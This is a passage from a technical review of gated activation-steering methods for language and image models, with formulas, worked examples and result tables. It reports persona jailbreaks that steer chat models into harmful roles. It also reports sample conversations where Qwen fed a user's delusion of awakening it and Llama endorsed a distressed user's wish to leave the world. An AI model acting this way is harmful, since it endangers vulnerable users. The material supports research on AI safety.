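GCAV-Output has the highest score on the chat model, but a simple prompt comes within 3 percentage points with about half the perplexity. With 1,000 reviews, a gap of that size could be due to chance. On the base model, GCAV-Output scores half a point above the prompt and below Arithmetic, though Arithmetic's perplexity is again far higher. GCAV-Input does worse than prompting on both models. The table has no row for the unsteered models, so it shows how the methods compare but not how much any of them changed the sentiment.

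The case for GCAV over prompting is therefore stronger for toxicity, which the prompt slightly increased in both models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that naming toxicity in the prompt may encourage it.

### Choosing layers and combining three concepts

Because GCAV trains a classifier at every layer, the classifiers' accuracy on new examples can guide the choice of layers to steer with little extra computation. Zhang and colleagues tested this for sentiment in the chat model by steering six groups of layers in turn, from layers 0–5 to layers 25–30. Steering success was highest just after layer 10 and then declined. From about layer 5 onwards, it roughly followed the classifiers' accuracy.

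Six groups of layers and one concept are a small test, however, and Billa's probes were accurate even at layers where steering did nothing.

In another experiment on the chat model, Zhang and colleagues combined positive sentiment, formal style and sports. They raised the control strength for sports while holding the other two fixed. With GCAV, the text became steadily more about sports, while formality and sentiment stayed fairly stable and even improved a little. With ActAdd, the topic hardly changed as the strength rose, but formality and sentiment varied considerably. This is what we would expect from adding overlapping vectors. However, ActAdd also used different vectors, so GCAV's joint optimisation may not account for the whole difference.

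A concept's own classifier, used as the gate, can detect that the concept is missing from an answer, but judging whether it belongs there requires a separate detector. For example, in a sample output from Zhang and colleagues, a model steered towards sports refused to explain how to make a bomb, but its refusal mentioned "dangerous sports equipment" and advised playing sports safely.

### How much of the benefit comes from the gate?

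GCAV differs from ActAdd in both its direction, which comes from a trained classifier, and its strength, which is computed for each prompt. Zhang and colleagues don't report a test that changes only one of these. An obvious test would add the same CAV at the same layers but use one fixed strength for every prompt, tuned as carefully as GCAV's limit. They do show that GCAV assigns larger strengths to more toxic prompts, which suggests that the classifier responds to toxicity in new text. The gate can't be useful without this, but it isn't evidence that the gate improves the output.

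Gao and colleagues made half of the missing comparison by keeping GCAV's strength rule and changing the direction. They compared the logistic classifier with Gaussian Concept Subspace, which represents a concept by a distribution of directions. A language model rated how strongly text generated from neutral film-review prompts expressed the target sentiment, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 2.88 with the logistic classifier and 2.14 with Gaussian Concept Subspace, and text quality was about the same. Direction therefore makes some difference even when the strength rule is the same.

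*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) describes a different kind of steering, which changes selected numbers within an activation, each in proportion to its current value. Its average accuracy on reasoning and mathematics questions in Gemma 2 9B was 83.96 per cent. This fell to 82.05 per cent when a fixed vector, the same for every input, replaced the proportional push, and to 83.04 per cent when all the selected numbers shared a single multiplier. Adapting the push to the input seems to help modestly here, but the method has no classifier and no limit to meet. The benefit of adding GCAV's gate to its direction has not been measured.

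### Meeting the limit without changing the text

GCAV guarantees only the classifier's probability at the steered layer, and the text may not follow.

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) derived the same formula from control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system within set bounds. They look for the smallest changes, across all steered layers, that keep a classifier's score within an allowed range. This problem has no simple solution because a change at one layer affects all later ones, so they solve it for each layer separately. Their result shows that GCAV's step is the shortest possible at a given layer in any direction, not only along v. Their method, LiSeCo, can set both a lower and an upper limit on the score, and it recomputes the step for every token the model writes.

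They tested it on toxicity, sentiment and switching from English to Spanish in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. They set narrow target ranges from one end of the scale to the other, and the classifiers' scores after steering always fell within the range, as the formula requires. The generated text matched the targets less closely. Lower targets consistently gave fewer toxic or negative continuations, but even the most extreme targets did not eliminate them. They could steer across the full range only when switching languages.

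The classifiers were nearly 100 per cent accurate for language, about 90 per cent for toxicity and about 80 per cent for sentiment. Yet steering could shift the text's sentiment over a wider range than its toxicity.

Cheng and Amo Alonso show that the guarantee extends to the text only if the classifier correctly predicts the output's score at every activation the model can reach, including activations altered by steering, which are unlike anything in the training data. They consider this condition unrealistic. Classifiers trained on ordinary sentences also transferred unevenly to other kinds of text. When the researchers steered English prompts towards Spanish, a language detector gave Gemma's continuations an average probability of 0.91 of being Spanish. The average fell to 0.29 for prompts taken from computer code, and to 0.61 for European Parliament proceedings, often because the model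 wrote in French or Portuguese. Llama's average fell only from 0.99 to 0.89 on code.

Gao and colleagues found an even wider gap. The classifiers reached their extreme targets at every layer and prompt, but the judged strength of the target sentiment rose only from 1.74 out of 10 without steering to 2.88. These scores cover only the 160 of 300 cases in which every method produced a valid output, so they may overstate the quality of the steered text. In one printed example, the model was steered towards hate speech with a classifier probability of at least 0.9999, but it wrote that understanding diverse perspectives makes society richer and more inclusive.

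Part of the reason may be that GCAV steers along a filter. In the earlier suppressor example, suppose GCAV moves the average concept activation, (1, 0), until the optimal classifier gives it the same low probability as the average comparison activation, (−1, 0). The shortest step that does this ends at (−0.22, 0.98). The first number, which carries the concept, has moved only about 60 per cent of the way to −1, and the second has changed when it should have stayed at 0.

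The gate doesn't have to use the classifier's own direction. Gao and colleagues write the rule in a more general form, for any steering vector u of length one:

strength = (s₀ − b − w · h) / (w · u)

If u is the difference of means, the same example needs a strength of −2 and ends at (−1, 0), the average comparison activation. The step is longer but changes the right number. The formula works only if w · u is positive, so that moving along u raises the logit. Gao and colleagues skip any layer where it isn't. They used the classifier's direction in their experiments, so a direct comparison of the two versions on real text would be useful.

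### Capping activations along the Assistant axis

A limit can also come from measurements of the model's normal behaviour, without a classifier. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses such a limit to stop chat models from drifting out of the helpful character their developers trained them to play.

To find the direction, the researchers asked three open models to play 275 roles, such as a lawyer, a ghost or a swarm, and to answer the same 240 questions in each. They also recorded answers without a role. The Assistant axis is a difference of means: the average activation for ordinary answers minus the average for the roles that the model played fully. Adding this vector made models less willing to adopt harmful roles. Subtracting it made them more likely to claim a human past, and subtracting a large amount often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

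Lu and colleagues then set a floor, τ, on an activation's position along the axis v:

h′ = h − v × min(v · h − τ, 0)

If the position v · h is already at least τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, the formula adds just enough of v to raise the position to τ. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 1, the activation (1, 1) has a position of 1.4 and stays as it is. The activation (0.2, 0.1) has a position of 0.2, so the formula adds 0.8v, giving (0.68, 0.74), whose position is 1. This is GCAV's rule for adding a concept, with v as the classifier's weights, no constant term, and τ in place of s₀. Lu and colleagues call it activation capping, although here it sets a lower limit.

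They chose τ from the positions of 912,000 answers, some in role and some not. Of the four values they tried, the 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. They report that it is also close to the average position of the model's ordinary answers, so many of those answers probably fall a little below the floor and get a small push. This may explain why the gate does little harm even though it is often on. Capping a single layer had little effect. The best settings capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B (46 to 53) and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B (56 to 71).

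The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, here by telling it to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed, and a few rose slightly. But the jailbreaks had originally succeeded between 65 and 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, so a 60 per cent reduction would still leave at least a quarter of them working. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the floor that gave the best trade-off on these same measures, which may make the result somewhat optimistic. They compared capping's benchmark scores with those of the unsteered model, which does not show whether a constant push along the same axis would have lowered the scores more.

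The models also drifted without any jailbreak attempt. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to their usual position while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed their emotional problems or pressed the model about its own consciousness. The latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the position of the next reply. This favours a gate that keeps measuring the activation over one that decides once at the start of a conversation.

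In one conversation, a simulated user came to believe they were awakening Qwen and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen told them they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen answered more cautiously and did not encourage the delusion. In another conversation, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version identified the messages as signs of serious distress. These few replayed conversations illustrate what capping can do, but they can't show how often it would help real users.

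The axis measures distance from the model's usual character, which is only loosely related to harm. The correlation between a model's position after one message and its rate of harmful answers to the next was between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the usual character, although the demon gave more harmful answers. A floor on the axis would push both back by about the same amount, so it could also interfere with harmless fiction and role-play, which the four ability tests do not cover.

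The right floor also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that floors set on English data do not transfer to other languages. It compared the average position of Qwen's ordinary answers in different languages with the floor that Lu and colleagues' method gives for English, over the same eight layers. If a language's ordinary answers lie below that floor, capping steers the model even when nothing is wrong, and if they lie far above it, the model can drift a long way before capping has any effect.

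## How can a separate detector switch steering on and off?

GCAV and activation capping measure the same quantity that they change. This works for toxicity, because the feature that triggers steering is also the one to remove, but it doesn't work for refusal. If GCAV required a high probability from a refusal classifier, it would steer every ordinary answer until the classifier scored it as a refusal. A rule such as "if the request is about hate speech, refuse" needs a detector that recognises the condition (hate speech) in the prompt and a steering vector that produces the behaviour (refusal) in the answer.

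*Genesis Steering* (2026) cites evidence that models can represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Using a separate vector for each is useful when a model has had little safety training. Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model based on Llama 3 8B, refuses only 19 per cent of the harmful requests in the test described below, yet its activations distinguish most of these requests from harmless ones. Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, uses these activations to decide when to add a refusal vector.

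### Extracting the two vectors

To build the behaviour vector, Lee and colleagues combine each of 100 harmless instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal and 100 of a helpful answer, which gives 10,000 pairs. For example, "Explain dark matter" appears with "Sorry I can't" and with "Sure! Let me". They average the activations over the tokens of the opening only. Because each instruction appears with both kinds of opening, the subject of the instruction can't account for the difference between their activations.

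For the condition vector, a language model wrote 4,050 harmful requests modelled on questions in Sorry-Bench, a collection covering 45 categories of harm. Each request was paired with a random instruction from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and the activations were averaged over the whole prompt.

In both cases, Lee and colleagues subtract the average of all the examples and take the first principal component at each layer. This works only if the intended difference is the largest one in the data. That is plausible for the openings, but the harmful and harmless requests differ in more than harm. Several of the harmless examples they print are short exercises, such as naming the continent Tunisia is in, while several of the harmful ones ask for insults about someone the user dislikes. The condition vector may therefore partly separate exercises from personal complaints.

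### A similarity test that loses the sign

To check the condition, CAST projects the activation h onto the condition vector c, which gives the part of h that lies along c:

projection = ((c · h) / (c · c)) × c

It then takes the cosine similarity between h and the projection. The dot product of the two is (c · h)² / ‖c‖², and the length of the projection is |c · h| / ‖c‖. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives

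cos(h, projection) = |c · h| / (‖c‖ × ‖h‖) = |cos(h, c)|

The result is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. The projection only removes the sign, so the separation between the two kinds of prompt comes from how closely h aligns with c. In their conference slides, Lee and colleagues instead credit the projection with this separation.

For example, if c = (1, 0), the activations (3, 4) and (−3, 4) have cosines of 0.6 and −0.6 with c, but CAST's test gives 0.6 for both. If harmful and harmless prompts had cosines of equal size but opposite sign, the test could not separate them.

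Subtracting the average from the activations before the test would create this problem, because the averages of two equally large sets lie on opposite sides of zero once their common average is at zero. CAST tests the original activation, so both sets can fall on the same side, one closer to zero than the other, and the sign then doesn't help tell them apart. The harmful set may be the closer one, so the switch has to turn on above the threshold in some layers and below it in others. In Hermes 2 Pro, it turns on when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048.

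Lee and colleagues also apply tanh to each number in the projection before computing the similarity. Tanh hardly changes small numbers (0.1 becomes 0.0997) but squeezes large ones towards 1 or −1. If all the numbers are small, the identity above still holds almost exactly. If some are large, the squeezed vector no longer points along c, so the similarity also depends on parts of h perpendicular to c.

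Suppose c is (0.6, 0.8). The activations (−1, 7) and (−7, −1) have cosines of 0.71 and −0.71 to c, so the plain test gives 0.71 for both. With tanh, the results are 0.60 and 0.80. The test now distinguishes these two activations, but tanh has not restored the sign, because h and −h still give the same result.

Lee and colleagues justify this step only by saying that it makes behaviour more predictable. The step may often make little difference. When the similarity is below 0.1, the numbers in the projection are typically less than a tenth the size of those in the activation, so few are likely to be large enough for tanh to change much. Using the signed cosine would be simpler and would keep the information that the projection discards.

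### Setting the switch

Lee and colleagues choose the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison with a grid search. It tries many combinations and keeps the one with the highest F1 score on the training prompts:

F1 = 2 × correct triggers / (2 × correct triggers + false triggers + misses)

If a setting triggers on 80 of 100 harmful prompts and 2 of 100 harmless ones, its F1 score is 160 / (160 + 2 + 20), or about 0.88. The search has to be repeated for each model, because useful thresholds were between 0 and 0.1 in Hermes 2 Pro but between 0.4 and 0.6 for harmfulness in Zephyr. Extra training prompts soon stop improving the result. Lee and colleagues chose the steering strength and the steered layers by hand.

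In every model listed, the check for harmfulness comes at an earlier layer than the steering, so its result is available before the activation reaches the first steered layer. In Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the check is at layer 7 and the first refusal vector is at layer 15.

CAST makes this check only once, when the model first processes the prompt. If the condition holds, it adds the refusal vector at every token the model then generates. This takes little computation, but CAST cannot later stop steering that was triggered by mistake, or start steering if an innocent-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer.

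### Refusal rates with and without the condition

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, none of which they had used to extract the vectors. The table gives the refusal rates, in percent, for three of the seven models.

| Model | Prompts | Unsteered | Refusal vector always on | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | Harmful | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 |
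| | Harmless | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT 7B | Harmful | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 |
| | Harmless | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | Harmful | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 |
| | Harmless | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |

The refusal vector makes the models almost useless when applied without the condition. Adding the condition preserves most of the increase in refusals of harmful prompts, while the refusal rate for harmless prompts rises by at most 2.2 percentage points. For comparison, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained for safety, refused 88.4 per cent of the harmful prompts and 3 per cent of the harmless ones without steering.

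The table also gives a rough estimate of how often the switch turned on. In Hermes 2 Pro, CAST produced (83.3 − 19.3) / (98.0 − 19.3), or 81 per cent, of the increase in refusals of harmful prompts that constant steering produced. If the prompts that the switch missed were otherwise typical, it turned on for about 81 per cent of the harmful prompts. The same calculation gives 82 to 83 per cent for the other two models, and between 1 and 2 per cent for harmless prompts in all three. In a fourth model, Danube 3 Chat, the refusal vector was a larger problem than the switch. Even constant steering raised refusals of harmful prompts only from 46 to 77 per cent, and CAST raised them to 70.

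These figures may overstate how well the detector recognises harm. The harmful training prompts were modelled on Sorry-Bench and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, which are also the sources of the test prompts. A detector could therefore do well by learning to tell the two collections apart by style. A harmless question about a quarrel or a harmful request phrased as a school exercise would be a harder test.

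Lee and colleagues also count refusals generously. In addition to using a refusal classifier, they count any reply that contains one of a list of expressions, including "sorry", "illegal" and "violence". A model that complied with a harmful request but mentioned that the act was illegal would count as refusing. This affects the rates before and after steering, so the absolute figures are less reliable than the large increases.

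For refusals, a program could use the detector without steering and print a standard message whenever the condition is detected, which would guarantee a refusal each time. The test is therefore better evidence about the detector than about the advantage of steering. A behaviour vector is more useful for changes that a fixed message can't make, such as a different tone or style in an otherwise normal answer.

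### Several conditions for one behaviour

One broad condition, "harmful", may not match what a system's owner wants it to refuse. Lee and colleagues therefore trained separate condition vectors for hate speech, sexual content, crime planning, legal opinions and health advice. They had GPT-4o rewrite ordinary Alpaca prompts for each subject while keeping a similar sentence structure. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law" and "Write three factors affecting digestive well-being". Each vector contrasts 700 prompts on its own subject with 3,500 from the other four subjects and the original prompts. This design is better than comparing Sorry-Bench with Alpaca, because sentence structure no longer reveals the subject.

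The conditions can then share one refusal vector. For the rule "if the request is about hate speech or asks for a legal opinion, refuse", the gate is

g = 1 if the hate speech condition or the legal condition holds, and 0 otherwise

Each condition has its own layer, threshold and comparison. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the check for legal opinions requires a similarity below 0.03 at layer 4, while the check for hate speech requires one above 0.013 at layer 7. Lee and colleagues used an "or" rule to add refusals of legal and health questions to the model's existing refusals of hate speech and crime planning, and the model still answered ordinary prompts. Each condition added to an "or" rule brings false triggers as well as correct ones, so every condition has to be more reliable as the list grows.

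### Confining a model to one subject

Reversing the comparison turns the switch on for exactly those prompts that previously left it off. A designer can then use a condition vector for health to enforce the rule "if the request is not about health, refuse" without listing every other subject. This might suit a medical assistant. Lee and colleagues tested reversed conditions on four subjects that were not in the training data (gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware), and refusals increased on these too. For most target subjects, CAST also confined the model better than a prompt telling it to answer only on that subject.

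The method works less well for subjects that resemble others. When the condition was reversed to make the model refuse everything outside one subject, it worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions. Lee and colleagues used a separate language model to measure how far the prompts on each subject were, on average, from those on the others. The reversed condition added more refusals on other subjects when its own subject was more distinct. This makes sense because the test compares a single number with a threshold. A question about copyright and a plan for a robbery both involve the law, so their activations may have similar cosines to the legal condition vector. A threshold loose enough to accept every legal question will also accept some requests about crime.

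### Correcting an image classifier only when necessary

Separating the condition from the change can also fix a weakness in the correction that Anders and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, which applies to every picture whether or not it contains the unwanted feature. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that uses hurdles to recognise horses. If the vector for hurdles overlaps with the one for stripes, removing the hurdle vector from every picture could make zebras harder to distinguish from horses.

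Bareeva and colleagues propose five conditions for applying the correction:

- The network predicts a class associated with the unwanted feature.
- A detector finds the feature in the picture.
- An explanation method shows that the feature influenced the prediction.
- The picture belongs to a group that the network is known to classify for the wrong reason.
- An expert inspects the explanation and decides.

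They tested the first two, separately and together. The detector is a support vector machine (SVM), and the correction vector is a pattern, as Pahde and colleagues recommend. Unlike CAST, the class condition requires the network to finish its prediction first, then rerun the remaining layers if a correction is needed.

An experiment with computer-generated birds shows why the choice of condition matters. Bareeva and colleagues added a green box to a third of the training pictures of class 0 and labelled them as class 1. ResNet18 then recognised only 12.1 per cent of class 0 birds next to a green box, but its accuracy on clean pictures was 98.8 per cent. Correcting every picture raised accuracy on class 0 birds with the box to 100 per cent but cut accuracy on clean pictures to 40.1 per cent, because clean birds of class 1 also had high values along the CAV and the correction pushed many of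 them into class 0. The class condition didn't help, since it also triggered on every correct prediction of class 1. Using the SVM as the condition gave 97.6 per cent accuracy on clean pictures and 97.0 per cent on those with the box.

In the other two networks, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, correcting every picture made the classification of birds with a green box even worse. Adding a condition preserved accuracy on clean pictures, but the correction still did not help on pictures with the box.

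Bareeva and colleagues then used ISIC2019, the collection of skin photographs, and corrected for band-aids, skin markings and bright reflections. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on real photographs without these features ("clean") and on a test set where they added a reflection to every photograph ("reflection").

| Correction | ResNet18, clean | ResNet18, reflection | VGG16, clean | VGG16, reflection | EfficientNet-B0, clean | EfficientNet-B0, reflection |
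|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 50.1 | 79.5 | 20.1 | 85.3 | 57.9 |
| Every picture | 61.0 | 45.1 | 63.8 | 56.8 | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| If class predicted | 83.3 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 47.7 | 78.6 | 65.7 |
| If feature detected | 83.0 | 46.2 | 79.2 | 27.6 | 83.5 | 59.8 |
| If both | 83.0 | 50.3 | 79.2 | 27.4 | 84.4 | 63.0 |

On clean photographs, constant correction lowered accuracy by 16 to 34 percentage points, while requiring both conditions kept the drop below 1 point. On pictures with reflections, the class condition worked best in ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, but constant correction was best in VGG16, at 56.8 per cent against 47.7. A gate has the least to offer on these pictures, because they all need the correction and any failure to trigger leaves one uncorrected.

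VGG16's detector seems to have missed many of the reflections, since gated correction recovered only 7.5 of the 36.7 points that constant correction gained, although the detector was 93.4 per cent accurate on held-out examples. Those examples could include up to five clean pictures for each one with the feature, so a detector that never found anything could have scored 83 per cent. The share of affected inputs that a gate catches is more informative than its overall accuracy.

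A condition also does not stop the correction from lowering accuracy on the pictures that trigger it. Before any correction, EfficientNet-B0 correctly classified 83.9 per cent of the real photographs with band-aids, markings or reflections. Every version of the correction, conditional or not, reduced this to about 60 per cent.

### A graded gate for image generation

CAST and the correction by Bareeva and colleagues apply either the full change or none. Later methods for refusal often vary the strength of the change. One of them, AdaSteer, computes the strength from both a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026). *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) uses a related idea to keep unwanted content out of generated images by steering Flux.1, a model that turns random noise into an image in several steps, guided by a text prompt.

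The steering vector is a difference of means between activations for prompts with and without the concept, such as "an elephant in cyberpunk style" and "an elephant". Konovalova and colleagues compute one vector for each token position and subtract it to suppress the concept. The strength comes from two other measurements:

strength = base strength × SVM factor × prompt factor

The SVM estimates the probability p that the current activation contains the concept. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, its factor is p / (1 − p), with a maximum of 20. A probability of 0.1 gives a factor of 0.11, 0.5 gives 1, and 0.9 gives 9. This factor grows exponentially with the logit until it reaches the maximum, whereas GCAV's strength grows in proportion to the logit's distance from its limit. The prompt factor is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the prompt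 and of the concept's name. Negative values count as zero, and the maximum for Flux.1 is usually 0.15.

The SVM could also have supplied the steering direction. Konovalova and colleagues compared ways of computing the direction for suppressing the cartoon dog Snoopy, using a version of SHIFT that steers the output of the attention mechanism. They measured how well the images still matched the name "Snoopy", so a lower score means better suppression. The score was 28.3 without steering, 23.9 with the SVM's direction and 22.8 with a single difference of means. Using a separate difference for each token position lowered it to 15.9, a much larger drop than the one from replacing the SVM's direction with the single difference of means.

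They tested the SVM factor in the same version of SHIFT, on prompts that often lead to nude images. An automatic detector counted exposed body parts in the results:

| Method | Detections | Distance from real images (FID) | Match with captions (CLIP score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 612 | 31.63 | 31.59 |
| SHIFT without SVM factor | 230 | 71.09 | 31.45 |
| SHIFT with SVM factor | 122 | 68.72 | 31.54 |

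The last two columns measure side effects on images for 5,000 everyday captions, where a lower FID and a higher CLIP score are better. With the factor, SHIFT suppressed more nudity and had slightly smaller side effects, as a useful gate should. But both versions used the same base strength, which the factor can multiply by up to 20, so the actual pushes differed. A trade-off curve over several strengths would show whether a constant push could do as well. The FID values are also doubtful, because another table in the paper lists the attention version at the same strength and with identical detection counts, but an FID of 33.9 instead of 68.72. Konovalova and colleagues didn't repeat this test on their main version, which steers the output of whole blocks of the network.

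For the main version, they instead tested the prompt factor, which slightly improved both measures. With it, there were 105 detections and an FID of 31.91, compared with 112 detections and an FID of 32.1 for a similarly effective setting without it. They consider the prompt factor optional for suppressing one concept but essential for suppressing several at once.

The prompt factor separates named objects well. It reached its maximum for every prompt about Snoopy but for only 1.5 per cent of prompts about five other subjects, including Mickey Mouse and dogs. Artists' styles were harder to separate, because many unrelated prompts were weakly similar to the style. For styles, Konovalova and colleagues therefore set the factor to zero whenever the similarity was below 0.2. CAST also had difficulty separating subjects that resemble one another.

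To suppress seven kinds of harmful content together, SHIFT adds up seven vectors, each with its own gate. The share of images that an automatic check flagged as inappropriate fell from 40.6 to 14.0 per cent. However, for six harmful categories that Konovalova and colleagues compared, the vectors had cosine similarities between 0.81 and 0.96, so their sum points in nearly the same direction whichever gates are open. This is close to CAST's "or" rule, because several conditions control almost the same change.

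## Can steering be limited to particular tokens, image regions or neurons?

CAST checks the prompt once, then steers either every token of the reply or none. If a long answer contains one offensive phrase, CAST must either steer hundreds of harmless tokens too or leave the phrase unsteered. A more selective gate has to check each token's activation as the model writes, or even each number within the activation.

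### A gate for every token and layer

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, uses a logistic classifier at each layer to scale the push on each token. The scale is the classifier's probability that the token's activation belongs with the source examples, which show the behaviour to steer away from. If the steering rule adds a vector, a token with a logit of −2 gets 12 per cent of the full push, one with a logit of 0 gets half, and one with a logit of 2 gets 88 per cent. Tokens unlike the source examples therefore still get a small push, and no token gets more than the full one. GCAV's push has no maximum, but it is exactly zero once an activation meets its limit.

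Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tried the gate with the difference of means, with the direction perpendicular to a classifier's boundary, and with LinEAS, an earlier method that multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds a learned constant.

Steering at one layer affects the gates at later layers. If steering at layer 5 has already moved a token towards clean text, the gate at layer 6 gives a lower value and the steering there is weaker. The gates add a modest amount of computation: Qwen 2.5 7B generated text 2 to 6 per cent more slowly with DSAS than with the same steering ungated.

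### Training on sentence averages

The training labels apply to whole sentences, but a toxic sentence may contain only one toxic word. Labelling all its tokens as toxic would teach the classifier that words like "the" and "you" are toxic. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues therefore average the activations over each sentence and train the classifier on the averages. They first reduce each average to five principal components, which speeds up training without noticeably reducing the classifier's accuracy.

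Averaging over a sentence's tokens dilutes the concept, so the average toxic and clean sentences are closer together than toxic and clean tokens are. In Gemma 2 2B, the distance between tokens with gate values above 0.75 and tokens with values below 0.25 was on average 2.84 times the distance between the sentence averages. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use this to explain why DSAS works best at strengths above 1. The 2.84 figure may be too high, because picking the most extreme tokens on each side widens the gap.

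If the classifier learns nothing useful, its output stays near 0.5 for every token, which amounts to ungated steering at half strength. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added noise to the training activations, the trade-off curve moved towards this case. A failed gate is therefore no worse than ungated steering, but it doesn't protect clean text. They suggest skipping layers with low accuracy, or multiplying the gate by 2A − 1, where A is the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples. This turns off steering at a layer with 50 per cent accuracy and multiplies the gate by 0.8 at 90 per cent.

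### Why the control set can differ from the target set

An experiment that used bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxic content shows what the control set does. The source set had 32 sentences about bananas, and the target set had 32 refusals. The control set had 32 sentences with a similar structure to the source sentences but on other topics, such as the scientific name of the domestic cat. Without the control set, the gate would have been trained to leave only refusals unsteered, and it could easily have steered the sentence about cats.

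Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues show continuations of two prompts. One prompt began a story about an old man in a forest, and ungated steering with the difference of means turned it into a discussion of computer code. With DSAS, the model continued the story even at twice the steering strength. The other prompt was about a monkey that loves bananas. With the gated versions, the model wrote about cheese, wrote about apples and pears, or produced nonsense about numbered files. None of these continuations was a refusal, although the target set consisted of refusals, so the examples are better evidence that the gate limits unwanted changes than that the steering produces the intended behaviour.

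### Training the gate and the push together

In the basic method, each classifier learns from unsteered activations but then has to judge activations that earlier layers have steered. Joint training removes this mismatch by learning the gates and the LinEAS weights together, with steering switched on. It minimises

distance between steered source and target activations + γ × average squared change in control activations

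The distance compares the two sets as distributions because toxic sentences have no matching clean ones. The second term can directly compare each control sentence's steered activation with its unsteered one. Without this term, nothing penalises an open gate, and the learned gates stayed close to 1 for every token.

The weight γ sets the balance between reducing toxicity and preserving perplexity. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, raising it from 0.02 to 50 increased toxicity from 12.3 to 23.1 per cent but returned perplexity to the unsteered level. Joint training also allows other gate functions. One version uses a ReLU, which is exactly zero for negative logits and has no upper limit.

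### MERA

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, introduced MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention) to reduce a model's mistakes. A linear probe predicts the error from the activation h, and MERA looks for the smallest vector v that brings the prediction p down to a limit α:

minimise ‖v‖² subject to p(h + v) ≤ α

MERA uses the same gated step as GCAV. The main difference is that MERA calibrates the limit instead of leaving the user to choose it, and abstains from steering when it finds no confident correction.

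*In-Distribution Steering* (2025), which presents a related method, describes MERA as designed mainly for supervised tasks, not open-ended text. Hedström et al. present MERA as an addition to existing steering methods, but Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues consider it specific to steering along a classifier's direction and object that it assumes the text to protect is the same as the target text.

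### AlphaSteer

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, compute the push by multiplying the activation by a matrix Δ:

h′ = h + strength × Δh

Δh should be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r for harmful ones. To meet the first condition, the method makes Δ respond only to directions in which harmless activations have almost no component, called the null space. It then fits Δ to the harmful activations by regularised least squares.

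Suppose the harmless activations are (2, 0) and (3, 0), and the harmful ones are close to (2, 1). The harmless ones vary only in the first number, so Δ can depend only on the second. The fitted push is then roughly the second number times r, so (2, 1) gets all of r, (2, 0.5) gets half, and the harmless activations get nothing.

The same structure holds in thousands of dimensions. The regression has the same target, r, for every harmful prompt, so its solution always has the form

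Δh = (u · h) × r

for some vector u. AlphaSteer is therefore a linear detector multiplied by a refusal vector, but without the constant, the minimum of 0 and the maximum of 1 of a logistic gate. In the example, the activation (2, −1) would get −r, a push away from refusal.

### A gate that uses only the sign

A much simpler gate comes from Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*. They steer by rotating activations within a plane that contains the feature direction d, instead of adding a vector. Their adaptive version multiplies the change by

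mask = max(0, sign(h · d))

This is 1 if the activation has a positive component along d, and 0 otherwise. Zero is a sensible threshold for refusal because, after normalisation, harmful and harmless prompts tend to lie on opposite sides of it. CAST's similarity test discards the component's sign.

In two models with 3 billion parameters, rotating every activation often produced incoherent text, sometimes in the wrong language. With the mask, perplexity was lower, steadier and closer to that of unsteered text. Vu and Nguyen tested knowledge and reasoning only with the mask, so those tests don't show whether the mask preserved more ability than rotating every activation.

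### Toxicity within the same limits

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared these methods, except Angular Steering, with CAST and ungated steering. They used 32 source, 32 target and 32 control sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, and tested on prompts from TET, another collection. For each method, they considered only settings that raised Wikipedia perplexity by at most 5 per cent and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by at most 3 per cent of its original value, and chose the one with the lowest toxicity. The table gives toxicity as a percentage.

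| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| Difference of means | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Difference of means + DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Classifier direction | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
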